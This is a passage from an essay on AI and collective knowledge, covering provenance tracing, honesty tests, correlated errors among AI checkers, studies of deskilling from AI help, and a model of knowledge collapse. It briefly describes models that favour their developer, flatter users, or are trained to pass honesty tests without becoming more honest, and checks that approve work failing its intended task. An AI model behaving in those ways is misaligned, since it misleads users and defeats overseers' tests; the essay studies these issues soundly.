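Another way to end the regress is to trace claims back to evidence that did not come from an AI system. Forethought's proposed provenance tracing would do this for written claims. Suppose a briefing says the country's gas stores are half full. The system would split the briefing into claims and label each as fact or opinion, and as new or borrowed. It would follow the citations for the gas claim, perhaps from a news article to a regulator's press release to the storage companies' own figures, and infer likely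 sources where citations are missing. It would then rate each source, allowing for conflicts of interest and for articles that merely cite one another. Readers could open the whole chain or a one-screen summary, and public databases would let others reuse or challenge the results.

If an AI answer without sources counted as weak evidence, developers would have a reason to supply sources. But Forethought warns that errors could accumulate when language models work on one another's output. If a model handles each link in a five-link chain correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get the whole chain right only about 77 per cent of the time. A person can still open the most important link and check it.

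Reliability tracking would apply similar methods to people and organisations. The system would collect a politician's public statements, sort a sample of them into facts, predictions and promises, and check them against primary sources and later events. It would then rate each type of statement and note any patterns, such as overpromising on one topic. For vague statements, Forethought's best guess is to average over the plausible meanings. Politicians could protect their ratings by saying only dull things or deleting old mistakes, so the system would have to track those habits too. Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars.

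Forethought proposes public tests of AI systems' honesty and related virtues. In a "flip test", the tester asks the same question twice and changes only whose interests are at stake. A model is biased if it rates a safety lapse as less serious when its own developer is responsible than when a competitor is. Testers can also change the user's apparent opinion to see whether the model flatters people. Another test extracts every claim a careful reader could take from an answer and checks each against sources, so a model loses marks for wording that is true in one sense but misleading in another. Testers would vary their methods to make it harder for developers to train models to pass the tests without becoming more honest. Flip tests are especially useful against the regress of using AI to check AI because a person can see the bias by comparing two answers, without knowing which is right.

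Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut (2026), in *Some tools for collective epistemics*, hope that such tools will lead to a society that rewards honesty. Oliver Sourbut gives another argument for them in a comment on Forethought's newsletter. Most of what people know reaches them through long chains of retelling, he argues, so most of the work of collective epistemics is checking: finding where a claim came from, what it depends on, and what the best arguments against it are. Much of this is clerical, and AI can help by doing far more of it than people have time for, even if it has no new insights. *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*, by Goldhaber and Sourbut, sketches the infrastructure this would need, with language models doing the clerical work and people stepping in when judgement is needed.

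In the gas example, finding the storage companies' figures is clerical work, but deciding whether half-full stores are enough in October requires judgement, because it depends on how much gas the country uses in winter and how much it can import. Sourbut also thinks getting people to care about accuracy may be most of the problem. People who feel threatened, or who find it too hard to tell what is true, may fall back on loyalty to their own side, and better checking will not help them much unless they use it.

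### When the checker has the same blind spot

Suppose an AI system errs 5 per cent of the time, and a checker misses one error in ten. If the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the system's, 0.5 per cent of all answers are errors that get through. Now suppose that half the system's errors come from a blind spot that the checker shares. The checker misses all of those, which is 2.5 per cent of answers, and a tenth of the rest, which is 0.25 per cent. In total, 2.75 per cent get through, more than five times as many. Adding another checker with the same blind spot hardly helps:

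| Errors left in 100,000 answers | Independent checkers | Checkers that share the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| One checker | 500 | 2,750 |
| Two checkers | 50 | 2,525 |

AI systems from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. The mistakes of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different companies, so better models may not solve the problem.

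*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered legal questions wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

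Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent opinions a panel of models provides. If there are k models and the average correlation between their errors is r, the panel is worth about

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent votes. For nine models from seven developers, the correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. However many similar models someone added, it could never be worth more than about 2.6. The task was to decide how two sentences were logically related, and when all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time. If they had been independent, they would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. Kohli counted the most popular choice of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

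Forecasts seem to have the same problem, though it is harder to measure. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions. This probably overstates how much the models share mistaken beliefs, because the outcome of each question affects every forecaster's error in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief.

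Giving AI checkers outside evidence can help more than adding checkers. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, changed a number or a name in true statements and asked three small models whether the results were true. When a number was wrong, all three accepted the false statement about 3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and when a name was wrong, about 18 times as often. When the models had a trusted source for each statement, no false statement fooled all three. With sources found by a search program, the panel accepted fewer false statements than it did without sources, but it also rejected more true ones.

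Letting AI checkers confer can make their agreement less informative. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that groups of small models sometimes reach confident agreement on false claims. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, requiring three copies of one model to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent, but discussion improved the accuracy of panels of seven judges drawn from different models. People did best when they read a debate and then voted separately, with confident votes given more weight. This raised the accuracy of group decisions from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, and discussion after a debate did not improve accuracy further.

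### What people still have to understand

A proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement matches what people meant, and this matters outside mathematics too. Suppose an AI system writes a program to control the electricity grid and proves that the program will never overload a power line. A program that switches off every power station also meets this requirement, and the checker would accept its proof. Someone has to read the formal statement and know enough about electricity to notice that it doesn't require the program to supply customers. Liu and colleagues mention a similar weakness in training AI with automatic checks, where an incomplete check can approve work that fails at the intended task. Still, the checker saves people a lot of effort, because reading the statement and its definitions is usually much less work than reading the proof.

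The judge of a debate needs to know more. When a debater objects that a storage figure is three months old, the objection helps only if the official knows that gas stores fill up over the summer. An official who does not know this may be more impressed by a fluent reply than by a good objection. Readable reasoning can hide omissions, as a summary can. People may follow every step of an argument for buying gas without noticing that it omits the option of reducing demand. In provenance tracing, the reader needs to know whether the figures at the end of the chain measure what the claim is about.

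Relying on agreement takes less knowledge of the subject but more knowledge of the sources. An official who knows nothing about gas can still find out that two forecasts used the same regulator's data. It is harder to find out what two AI systems have in common. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. An organisation can look for shared errors by testing its AI systems on questions it already knows the answers to, but someone has to have found those answers without relying on the same systems.

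## What happens to people's own ability when they use AI help

Researchers have begun to measure whether people who use AI help can still do the work without it. Most let people use an AI system for a while, then take it away and test how well they work alone.

### A month of spotting fake news

The closest test of the dependence paradox used an AI system meant to help people recognise falsehoods. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), 67 people in the United States and Britain judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. In each of three sessions over a month, they first judged four items alone. They then discussed those items with a chatbot, which searched the web and argued for the right answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

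Accuracy was on average 21.3 percentage points higher after the conversations than before. But on the new items, which people judged without help, accuracy fell from session to session and was 15.3 percentage points lower in the last session than in the first. (The paper's abstract gives both figures as percentages, but they are percentage points.) Rani and colleagues call this a "dependency paradox", because the help improves immediate results while undermining people's ability to do without it. People recognised real news about as well as before but increasingly took fakes for real, perhaps because they had come to trust the chatbot to do the checking.

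The experiment also contains evidence that people had not lost the skill of spotting fakes. Each session began with a round that people did before using the chatbot that day. Accuracy in that round was 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, a difference small enough to be chance. If people had become worse in general, the decline should have appeared in this round too. Whatever lowered their accuracy seems to have set in during each session and largely worn off before the next. It may have been a habit of relying on the chatbot, or tiredness towards the end of a 40-minute session. Rani and colleagues had no comparison group that did the same tasks without AI, so they cannot separate the two or rule out that accuracy would have fallen anyway.

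The firmer finding is that people were no better at spotting fakes on their own after each had twelve conversations with a chatbot that explained its reasons. The chatbot was nearly always right because the researchers had removed the items it got wrong in advance.

The chatbot's design came from a more hopeful experiment. As Rani and colleagues describe it, Costello and colleagues asked people why they believed a conspiracy theory and had an AI system respond to those reasons. Belief fell by 22 per cent, and the reduction lasted. The effect disappeared when the researchers told the system to persuade people without counterevidence, so people seem to have responded to the facts, not just to the system's confidence.

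Costello's result is evidence that AI help can have a lasting effect. People still held a more accurate belief after the conversation ended, and they had heard reasons for it that answered their own objections. But the improvement was in their view of one theory, and Rani's experiment suggests that this may not help much with the next false claim. Costello's result is good news for someone who mainly wants fewer people to believe a particular falsehood, but people need the ability that Rani measured to check what an AI system tells them.

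### Four reasons for doing worse alone

People who do badly without AI may have one of four problems, which public discussion often merges:

- They never learned the skill, because AI did the work that would have taught it to them.
- They had the skill and lost it through lack of practice.
- They could still do the task but no longer want to make the effort.
- They misjudge their own ability, so they don't know when to seek help or when to doubt it.

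These problems need different remedies. An official who never learned how gas markets work may need a year of training, while one who has stopped making the effort may need only a deadline. Each problem also takes different evidence to detect. To show that people failed to learn a skill, researchers must compare them with others who practised without AI, while to show that people lost a skill, researchers need to know how good those people used to be. Researchers can judge effort by whether people attempt a task at all, and self-knowledge by whether people can predict their own scores.

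### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with adults in the United States. The experiments measured effort directly by letting people skip problems. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. About half had a chatbot for the first 12. It had already been given each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer just by typing "answer?" The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone worked on the last three problems alone. Pay did not depend on getting answers right.

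The second experiment repeated this with 667 people and a better design. The third gave 201 people reading questions from practice material for the SAT, the American college entrance test. After exclusions, the results on the last three problems were:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
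| Fractions, first | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could pass that test by copying its answers. Exclusions removed 41 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the group without AI lost more of its weakest members. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a test that everyone took before the chatbot appeared. The gap in accuracy shrank from 16 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

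In each experiment, skipped problems account for about half of the gap in accuracy, and wrong answers account for the rest. Adults are unlikely to forget fractions in ten minutes, so the wrong answers are probably due to less care, or to less practice, since the other group had just worked through the earlier problems themselves.

How people used the chatbot seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61 per cent who said they had used it mainly to get answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had a chatbot. This doesn't show that hints are harmless, because people chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, and Liu and colleagues warn that the differences may not be causal. People who ignored the chatbot solved 89 per cent, well above the 77 per cent of the group that had none.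 Ignoring a chatbot can hardly make someone better at fractions than not having one, so these people were probably more able or more determined to begin with, even though the groups had done about equally well on the short pretest.

Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder. Their experiments did not test this explanation. Another possible explanation is that participants, who were paid a flat fee and had just lost a free helper, saw little reason to continue doing arithmetic. An official with a forecast due has more reason to persist. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence for gradual disempowerment at the level of individual minds, but 15 minutes of fraction problems with nothing at stake can support only a small part of that claim.

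### Skills that people never acquire

There is better evidence that people learn less when AI does the work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran the programming experiment that Heidari and Mohseni cite. Fifty-two programmers completed two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

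The programmers who had the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which the paper reports as a 17 per cent gap. They were not significantly faster at the tasks either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap was widest on debugging, or working out why a program fails, which is the skill people most need when they review AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned to debug by making mistakes. That group typically ran into three errors, compared with one for the group with AI, and fixing some of these errors required understanding how Trio works.

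Programmers with the assistant varied a great deal. Four who had it write everything averaged 39 per cent on the quiz, while seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65 per cent. These groups are tiny and, as in Liu's experiment, people sorted themselves into them. (In a school mathematics experiment that randomly assigned students to different tools, those whose AI tutor withheld answers did no worse afterwards than students without AI.)

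In an early trial by Shen and Tamkin, 35 per cent of the people they had told not to use AI used it anyway. In the next trial, about 25 per cent did, even after more explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another platform, where they could check screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use outside help on the final problems. If some people used it anyway, the true effect could be larger or smaller than the measured one, depending on which group cheated more.

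Another experiment more closely resembles an official reading AI summaries. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and cognition, describes a study by Melumad and Yun in which people learned about a topic from either an AI system or Google search, then wrote advice for a friend without using either. Those who had used AI spent less time learning, learned less, and wrote shorter, less helpful advice. Melumad and Yun attribute this to Google users having to open several pages and combine what they found, which the AI system had already done for its users.

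All of these experiments were short. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same effect over years, using records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that serves more than four million students a year. It compares word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to solve by moving things on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9 per cent relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3 per cent for high-school students, and there was no detectable change for ten-year-olds. In a separate set of placement tests, answers to word problems also became quicker relative to graph problems, but only when nobody was supervising.

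The students also seem to have learned less. On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. That would take a student from 70 per cent right to about 64 per cent. On unsupervised tests, the same odds rose by 85 per cent. Weaker students or harder questions would have lowered both sets of results, so AI use is by far the most natural explanation for why they moved in opposite directions.

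The evidence is still indirect. Rismanchian and colleagues did not observe anyone using AI, and the students whose study time they measured were not the same students whose test results they analysed. The 25 per cent estimate is based on 6,698 answers, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 44 per cent. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. Each year's results also come largely from new students, so they don't show what several years of AI use did to any one person. They show what happened to successive groups, which is what matters to a community worried about replacing its experts.

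### Skills that people lose

To find out whether people lose skills, researchers need to study people who already have them. Experienced endoscopists are good subjects because researchers can count how many adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) they find. Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera, and AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the exam.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI system arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without it in the three months afterwards. If AI caused the fall, the doctors were missing adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would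 previously have found one.

The study could not establish that AI caused the fall. It compared one three-month period with the next, so the patients may have been different, or something else may have changed at the centres. The size of the fall is also uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of an AI system. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres. For the less experienced doctors, it was 31.9 per cent before, 39.5 with AI and 36.3 afterwards. For the experienced doctors, it was 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent. The change from before to after was not significant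 in either group. Six of the doctors did worse afterwards, five did better and two stayed about the same.

The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations during the same months in which they used AI for others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once the AI is gone. Similarly, Rani's participants did worse straight after using the chatbot but had largely recovered by the next session. A temporary decline would reflect reduced attention more than lost skill, but it would still matter for patients whose doctors use AI only on some days.

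The Norwegian trial may be less reassuring than it seems, because the experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it. Perhaps they never relied on it, so their own ability was never at risk. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, too few to reveal a modest decline. But other studies also point away from a lasting loss. Pedersen and colleagues cite one in which unaided detection rates did not fall over three years. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better later on, though it included only six endoscopists.

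### Whether thinking itself suffers

Some researchers make the broader claim that AI weakens both particular skills and people's capacity to think. The best-known evidence is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025). As the technology news site The Decoder describes the design, 54 people, mostly students, wrote 20-minute essays in three sessions over four months. One group used GPT-4o, another used a search engine, and the third used neither. The researchers recorded electrical activity in the participants' brains. In a fourth session, 18 of them returned. Those who had used the chatbot now wrote alone, and those who had written alone now used the chatbot.

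The chatbot users had the weakest connections between brain areas, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. These effects partly persisted when they wrote without the chatbot. Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt". Many people took the study as proof that chatbots damage the brain.

*Comment on* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026), a detailed critique of the study, shows that the study does not prove this. By their calculation, the design needed about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. The claim that the effects persist depends on the 18 participants who came back. The original researchers also ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings without explaining clearly how they corrected for false positives, and weaker connections need not mean that someone is thinking less. Being able to quote a sentence from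 an essay is a poor measure of understanding its argument. People who used a search engine could also quote their essays as well as those who used nothing, which counts against the idea that people build up a cognitive debt whenever they hand over part of the work.

Cash and colleagues give a reason to doubt the broader claim. They distinguish skills, such as arithmetic or flying an aeroplane, from basic abilities, such as selective attention and working memory (keeping information in mind while using it). They think AI will "almost certainly" interfere with learning a skill if it takes over the practice, but they describe basic abilities as "stubbornly resistant" to change. In years of research on brain training, people have improved at the exercises they practised but at little else. If even deliberate training barely improves these abilities, handing tasks to AI may not weaken them much.

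The inference is reasonable but not certain, because an ability that is hard to improve might still decline with neglect. Cash and colleagues point out that schooling seems to produce modest changes in basic abilities, and leave open what decades of AI use, or use in early childhood, might do.

Even if they are right, the dependence paradox still holds, because it concerns skills and knowledge rather than basic abilities. A minister with an excellent working memory who knows nothing about gas storage still cannot check a briefing on it. But the finding does make the loss look more reversible. If people's basic abilities are intact, they can learn the subject later, as long as someone is left to teach it.

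### Whether people notice

People who know they have learned little can do something about it. The programmers who used AI in Shen and Tamkin's experiment seem to have known. They rated their own learning lower than the other programmers rated theirs, and in their comments some described themselves as lazy or said they still had gaps in their understanding. But they gave these ratings after the quiz, which may itself have shown them what they didn't know. Rozenblit and Keil's participants likewise became less confident in their understanding after trying to explain how a zip works.

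Nothing comparable showed Rani's participants how well they were doing, and some of them grew more impressed with the chatbot. Eighteen of the 67 began as sceptics and ended the month saying that it had taught them to spot false news, although the group as a whole had got no better at it. Rani and colleagues treat this as false confidence. They may be right, but they measured a decline across the whole group, which does not show that these 18 declined. They also sorted participants rather loosely, using the same person's comments to illustrate both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

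This evidence gives some support to the paradox's fourth premise, that people do not notice the loss, but only where nothing tests them. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who never work alone never find out what they are capable of. They might then give up on some tasks they could have done, as well as overestimate their ability at others.

### From minutes to years

Liu and colleagues warn that if ten minutes of AI help has a measurable effect, the effect of years could be profound. That is possible, but we can't estimate the long-term effect by multiplying the short-term one. In their second experiment, people scored 6 points lower after a short session with the chatbot. If every further session lowered their scores by another 6 points, they would be unable to solve any fraction problems within an afternoon. Something must limit the effect, but a short experiment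 cannot show whether it levels off after an hour or keeps growing slowly for a decade. People may also adapt by learning to ask for hints or by doing some tasks themselves.

The age of the AI models matters less than one might expect. Rani, Shen and Tamkin, and Kosmyna all used GPT-4o, and Liu used GPT-5, all well behind the best models of late 2026. But Rani's chatbot argued only about items it had already judged correctly, and Liu's had the solutions in advance, so a more accurate model would change little in those two experiments. People can now hand over more of the work, however. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had to write questions and put the answers into their code, and some learned from doing so. An AI agent that takes a one-line request and returns a finished program removes both steps, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn less as a result.

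The four problems also differ in how safely we can project them into the future. People's willingness to try might return the next morning, but none of these studies checked whether it did. Lost skill may come back soon after people stop using AI, if the Norwegian trial is a guide, but people in most jobs are not going to stop. Failure to learn is the easiest to project because it does not have to build up over time. A programmer who gets through this week's work without learning Trio will still not know it in ten years, unless they have to learn it later.

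## How individual reliance could erode shared knowledge

A programmer who never learns Trio may not mind, as long as the chatbot keeps working. But some of the programmers who used to solve such problems themselves also posted their solutions publicly, so when they rely on a chatbot instead, there are fewer new solutions for others to find. Economists call an effect on people who had no part in a decision an externality. Externalities can leave everyone worse off even when each person's choice is sensible for them.

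*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model of how far individual reliance on AI could erode shared knowledge. In the model, a community's shared knowledge disappears under some conditions, even though the AI gives honest advice and people rely on it only as much as its accuracy warrants.

### Two kinds of knowledge from one act of learning

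General knowledge, such as how bonds work or what causes a disease, is useful to a whole community. Context-specific knowledge is about one person's situation, such as how much money an investor can afford to lose or which symptoms a patient has. Good decisions usually need both. Acemoglu and colleagues make the stronger assumption that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, so seeing a patient's symptoms would not help a doctor who had no idea how the disease works.

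People often acquire both kinds at once. Someone who reads about investing to plan for retirement learns how bonds work and also learns their own attitude to risk. An engineer who tracks down a rare bug fixes their own system and learns something that would help other engineers with the same software. The engineer's reward comes almost entirely from the fix. Writing a clear public explanation takes time and mostly benefits strangers, and one person's contribution doesn't noticeably change what that person can look up later.

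People therefore produce general knowledge largely as a by-product of solving their own problems. If an AI agent solves those problems for them, they no longer produce that knowledge.

### The model in three equations

Acemoglu and colleagues measure knowledge by its precision, which is higher when people are less uncertain. In each period a new group of people decides how much effort, e, to put into learning. Their knowledge of their own situation, Y, is

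Y = what they know at the start + h × e + A,

where h is how much a unit of effort teaches them and A is the accuracy of the AI's advice. They also inherit a stock of general knowledge, X. The value they can expect from their decisions is

w × G(X) + v × G(X) × G(Y) − the cost of effort,

where G is the chance that an estimate of a given precision is close enough to be useful, and w and v are fixed weights. The stock they leave to the next group follows from

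1 ÷ (next X) = 1 ÷ (X + g × N × e) + D.

Here N is the number of people who pool what they learn, g is how much general knowledge each unit of effort yields, and D is how fast the world changes. New diseases and financial products make old knowledge less useful, so a community's useful knowledge shrinks if it stops learning.

The multiplication in the second equation matters most because it means that the more general knowledge people have, the more they gain from learning about their own situation. A large X therefore encourages effort. People make less effort when A is high, because the AI has already told them much of what they would have found out. They choose how much effort to make based on what it adds to Y, and ignore what it adds to X.

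Suppose, to take invented figures, that people have an 80 per cent chance of getting the general part of a decision right and a 50 per cent chance of getting the personal part right. They get both right 40 per cent of the time. An AI adviser raises their chance on the personal part to 90 per cent, so they get both right 72 per cent of the time. If people then learn so much less that their chance on the general part eventually falls to 40 per cent, they get both right 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than before they had the adviser.

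### Why there can be a tipping point

Shared knowledge needs upkeep. If D is 0.05, the third equation implies that maintaining a stock of 4 requires adding 1 each period, while maintaining a stock of 2 requires adding only about 0.22. When the stock is small, halving it cuts the upkeep to roughly a quarter. A community that has lost knowledge therefore needs less upkeep, and whether it recovers depends on how sharply people cut their effort.

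Halving a small stock of shared knowledge reduces the reward for effort by about 29 per cent. If effort falls by about 2 per cent for every 1 per cent fall in the reward, people make half their previous effort. Maintaining the halved stock takes only a quarter, so the stock recovers. If effort instead falls by about 6 per cent for every 1 per cent, people make only an eighth of their previous effort, and the stock shrinks further. The dividing line is 4 per cent, at which effort falls to exactly a quarter.

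Below that line, more accurate advice smoothly lowers the long-run stock of general knowledge, which approaches zero only as accuracy increases without limit. Above the line, a community can end up in either of two stable conditions, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none, depending on how much it starts with. More accurate advice raises the minimum stock from which a community can recover and lowers the level at which a healthy one settles. Once accuracy passes the point where these two levels meet, every community eventually loses its general knowledge, however much it started with.

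Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate how much people reduce their effort when the reward for it falls, and a cut of more than 4 per cent for each 1 per cent fall is a strong response. They expect a weaker response in medicine, where professional standards set a minimum amount of training. The model therefore gives more reason to expect a gradual decline than a sudden collapse, at least in professions that require training.

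### Why less accurate advice could be better

In the model, a more accurate adviser helps people now but harms them later by eroding the community's general knowledge. As accuracy improves, each further gain helps less, because the advice is already close to perfect, and does more harm, because a community with little general knowledge left suffers more from each further loss. Long-run welfare therefore rises with accuracy up to a point and then falls. With near-perfect advice it falls almost to nothing, because people have almost no general knowledge of the world they have to act in, however well they know their own situation.

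Better pooling of human knowledge always helps. When more people share what they learn, the same effort adds more to the common stock, and a larger stock gives everyone more reason to learn. Wider sharing also lets the community tolerate more accurate AI, but the accuracy it can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who share. Making a very large community ten times larger raises that limit by only a fixed amount, so a community is unlikely to grow fast enough to keep pace with steadily improving AI.

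### A sketch with round numbers

A much simpler calculation shows the balance between learning and loss, using illustrative numbers rather than Acemoglu and colleagues' calibration. Suppose shared knowledge loses 10 per cent of its value each year as the world changes. Without AI, human effort adds an amount equal to 20 per cent of the stock each year. AI reduces that addition in proportion to its accuracy, measured from 0 to 1.

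| AI accuracy | People add | The stock changes by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | +10% a year |
| 0.4 | 12% | +2% a year |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 8% | −2% a year |
| 0.9 | 2% | −8% a year |

At an accuracy of 0.6, the stock halves in about 34 years, slowly enough that few people would notice in any one year. At 0.9, it halves in a little over eight years. The sketch leaves out how a shrinking stock discourages learning, which produces the tipping point in the full model.

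### If AI adds knowledge itself

In the basic model, all new general knowledge comes from people. This assumption is already out of date in mathematics, where AI systems proved many new results in 2026. Acemoglu and colleagues also extend the model so that AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge in every period. The stock then never falls to zero, although more accurate personal advice still reduces it. They think such additions are most plausible where a program can check the answer, as in games and formal proofs.

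But they hold the AI's contribution to shared knowledge fixed while its advice improves, and in practice the same progress is likely to improve both. In the sketch, to keep the stock of knowledge steady, AI would have to add 2 per cent of that stock each year when its advice has an accuracy of 0.6, and 8 per cent when the accuracy is 0.9. Nobody knows whether AI discoveries will grow that fast outside the fields where results are easy to check.

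A related objection is that people may not need general knowledge if an AI agent has it. Someone can follow the instruction "buy this fund" without knowing what a bond is. This weakens the assumption that personal advice is useless without general knowledge, but the agent still has to get its knowledge from somewhere. If it comes from people, their learning matters as much as before. If the agent can find things out for itself, decisions may stay good while people understand less and less of the reasons for them. People would then be less able to contest those decisions. The model would not include this loss, because it measures how well decisions turn out.

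### If AI improves pooling, or people like learning

AI can also help pool existing human knowledge, making it easier to find. In the sketch, if better pooling raised the yearly human contribution from 20 to 25 per cent of the stock, knowledge would hold steady when AI advice has an accuracy of 0.6. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that pooling improves exponentially as advice becomes more accurate. They find that general knowledge still vanishes at high accuracy unless pooling improves fast enough, and that it must improve faster if people give up learning more readily.

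AI systems that learn from people's beliefs and pass a combined view back to them can also do harm. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find that such systems cannot reliably improve what people learn if they update too quickly. They also find that replacing several specialised systems with a single global one leaves people worse informed in at least one respect.

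The blogger neosimbionte objects in *AI Will Not End Human Knowledge* that people may learn out of curiosity or pride, or because an employer requires it, and not only because it is efficient. If half of all learning in the sketch continued however good AI became, the stock would never shrink, because people would always add at least 10 per cent a year. If only a quarter continued, the stock would start to shrink when AI's accuracy reached about 0.67 instead of 0.5. The threshold in the full model also moves if the first few hours of study yield most of the general knowledge, since people who studied less would then lose little of it.

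In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins criticises the model for assuming that everyone in a generation is identical and that generations never overlap. Real communities include older members who learned before AI and can teach what they know. Robbins argues that adding them to the model would change its main results about stability. Older members would certainly slow a decline, but they can prevent one only if younger people want to learn from them.

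### Making advice worse on purpose

Acemoglu and colleagues propose that regulators limit the accuracy of personal AI advice, if necessary by adding random noise to it. Noise as large as the AI's uncertainty would halve the precision of the advice. If the stock of general knowledge is already too low, regulators would first impose a moratorium on such advice, so that people have to learn for themselves again. Once the stock had recovered, they would lift the moratorium and permanently cap accuracy at the level that is best in the long run.

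The policy would harm people who need advice now. A patient with an unusual illness would get a vaguer answer than the system could give, for the sake of people who may live decades later. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an endless future, so a finite moratorium, even one that lasts fifty years, has no effect on the average. Someone who gives weight to the people living through it could reasonably reject the policy. Users would also have a strong reason to seek out an AI system whose answers regulators had not made vaguer.

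The cap would also be hard to set. In the cases with a tipping point, the mathematics implies that for very large communities the best accuracy is between 80 and 100 per cent of the accuracy that causes collapse. A regulator who aimed for the best level and overshot slightly could cause the collapse the cap was meant to prevent, and nobody has yet measured that level.

Mandatory training is a gentler option. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the MIT centre that published the paper, points out that such training keeps AI from eliminating collective knowledge but not from eroding it. Governments could also pay people to write up what they learn, which would reward them directly for helping others and leave AI advice as good as before.

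An epistemic tool's effect on learning depends largely on the kind of knowledge it supplies. In the model, general knowledge, such as a public forecast of gas prices, encourages people to learn more, while personal advice, such as telling one minister how much gas to buy, discourages learning. The model therefore gives no reason to make public forecasts less precise. But it may overstate how much they encourage learning, since experiments on individuals suggest that people also learn less when AI gives them a finished explanation of a general subject.

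### What happened to Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions in public, is the most studied real case. An early preprint, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), estimated that ChatGPT reduced posting there by 15.6 per cent relative to four similar sites for which ChatGPT was a poorer substitute. Votes on posts hardly changed, which suggests the quality of posts did not fall.

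The later decline was much larger. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers questions about 30 programming languages from two years before ChatGPT's release to three years after. By the end, people were posting about 80 per cent fewer questions than the earlier trend predicted. The decline was steepest for the languages with the most existing questions, which AI systems had probably learned best.

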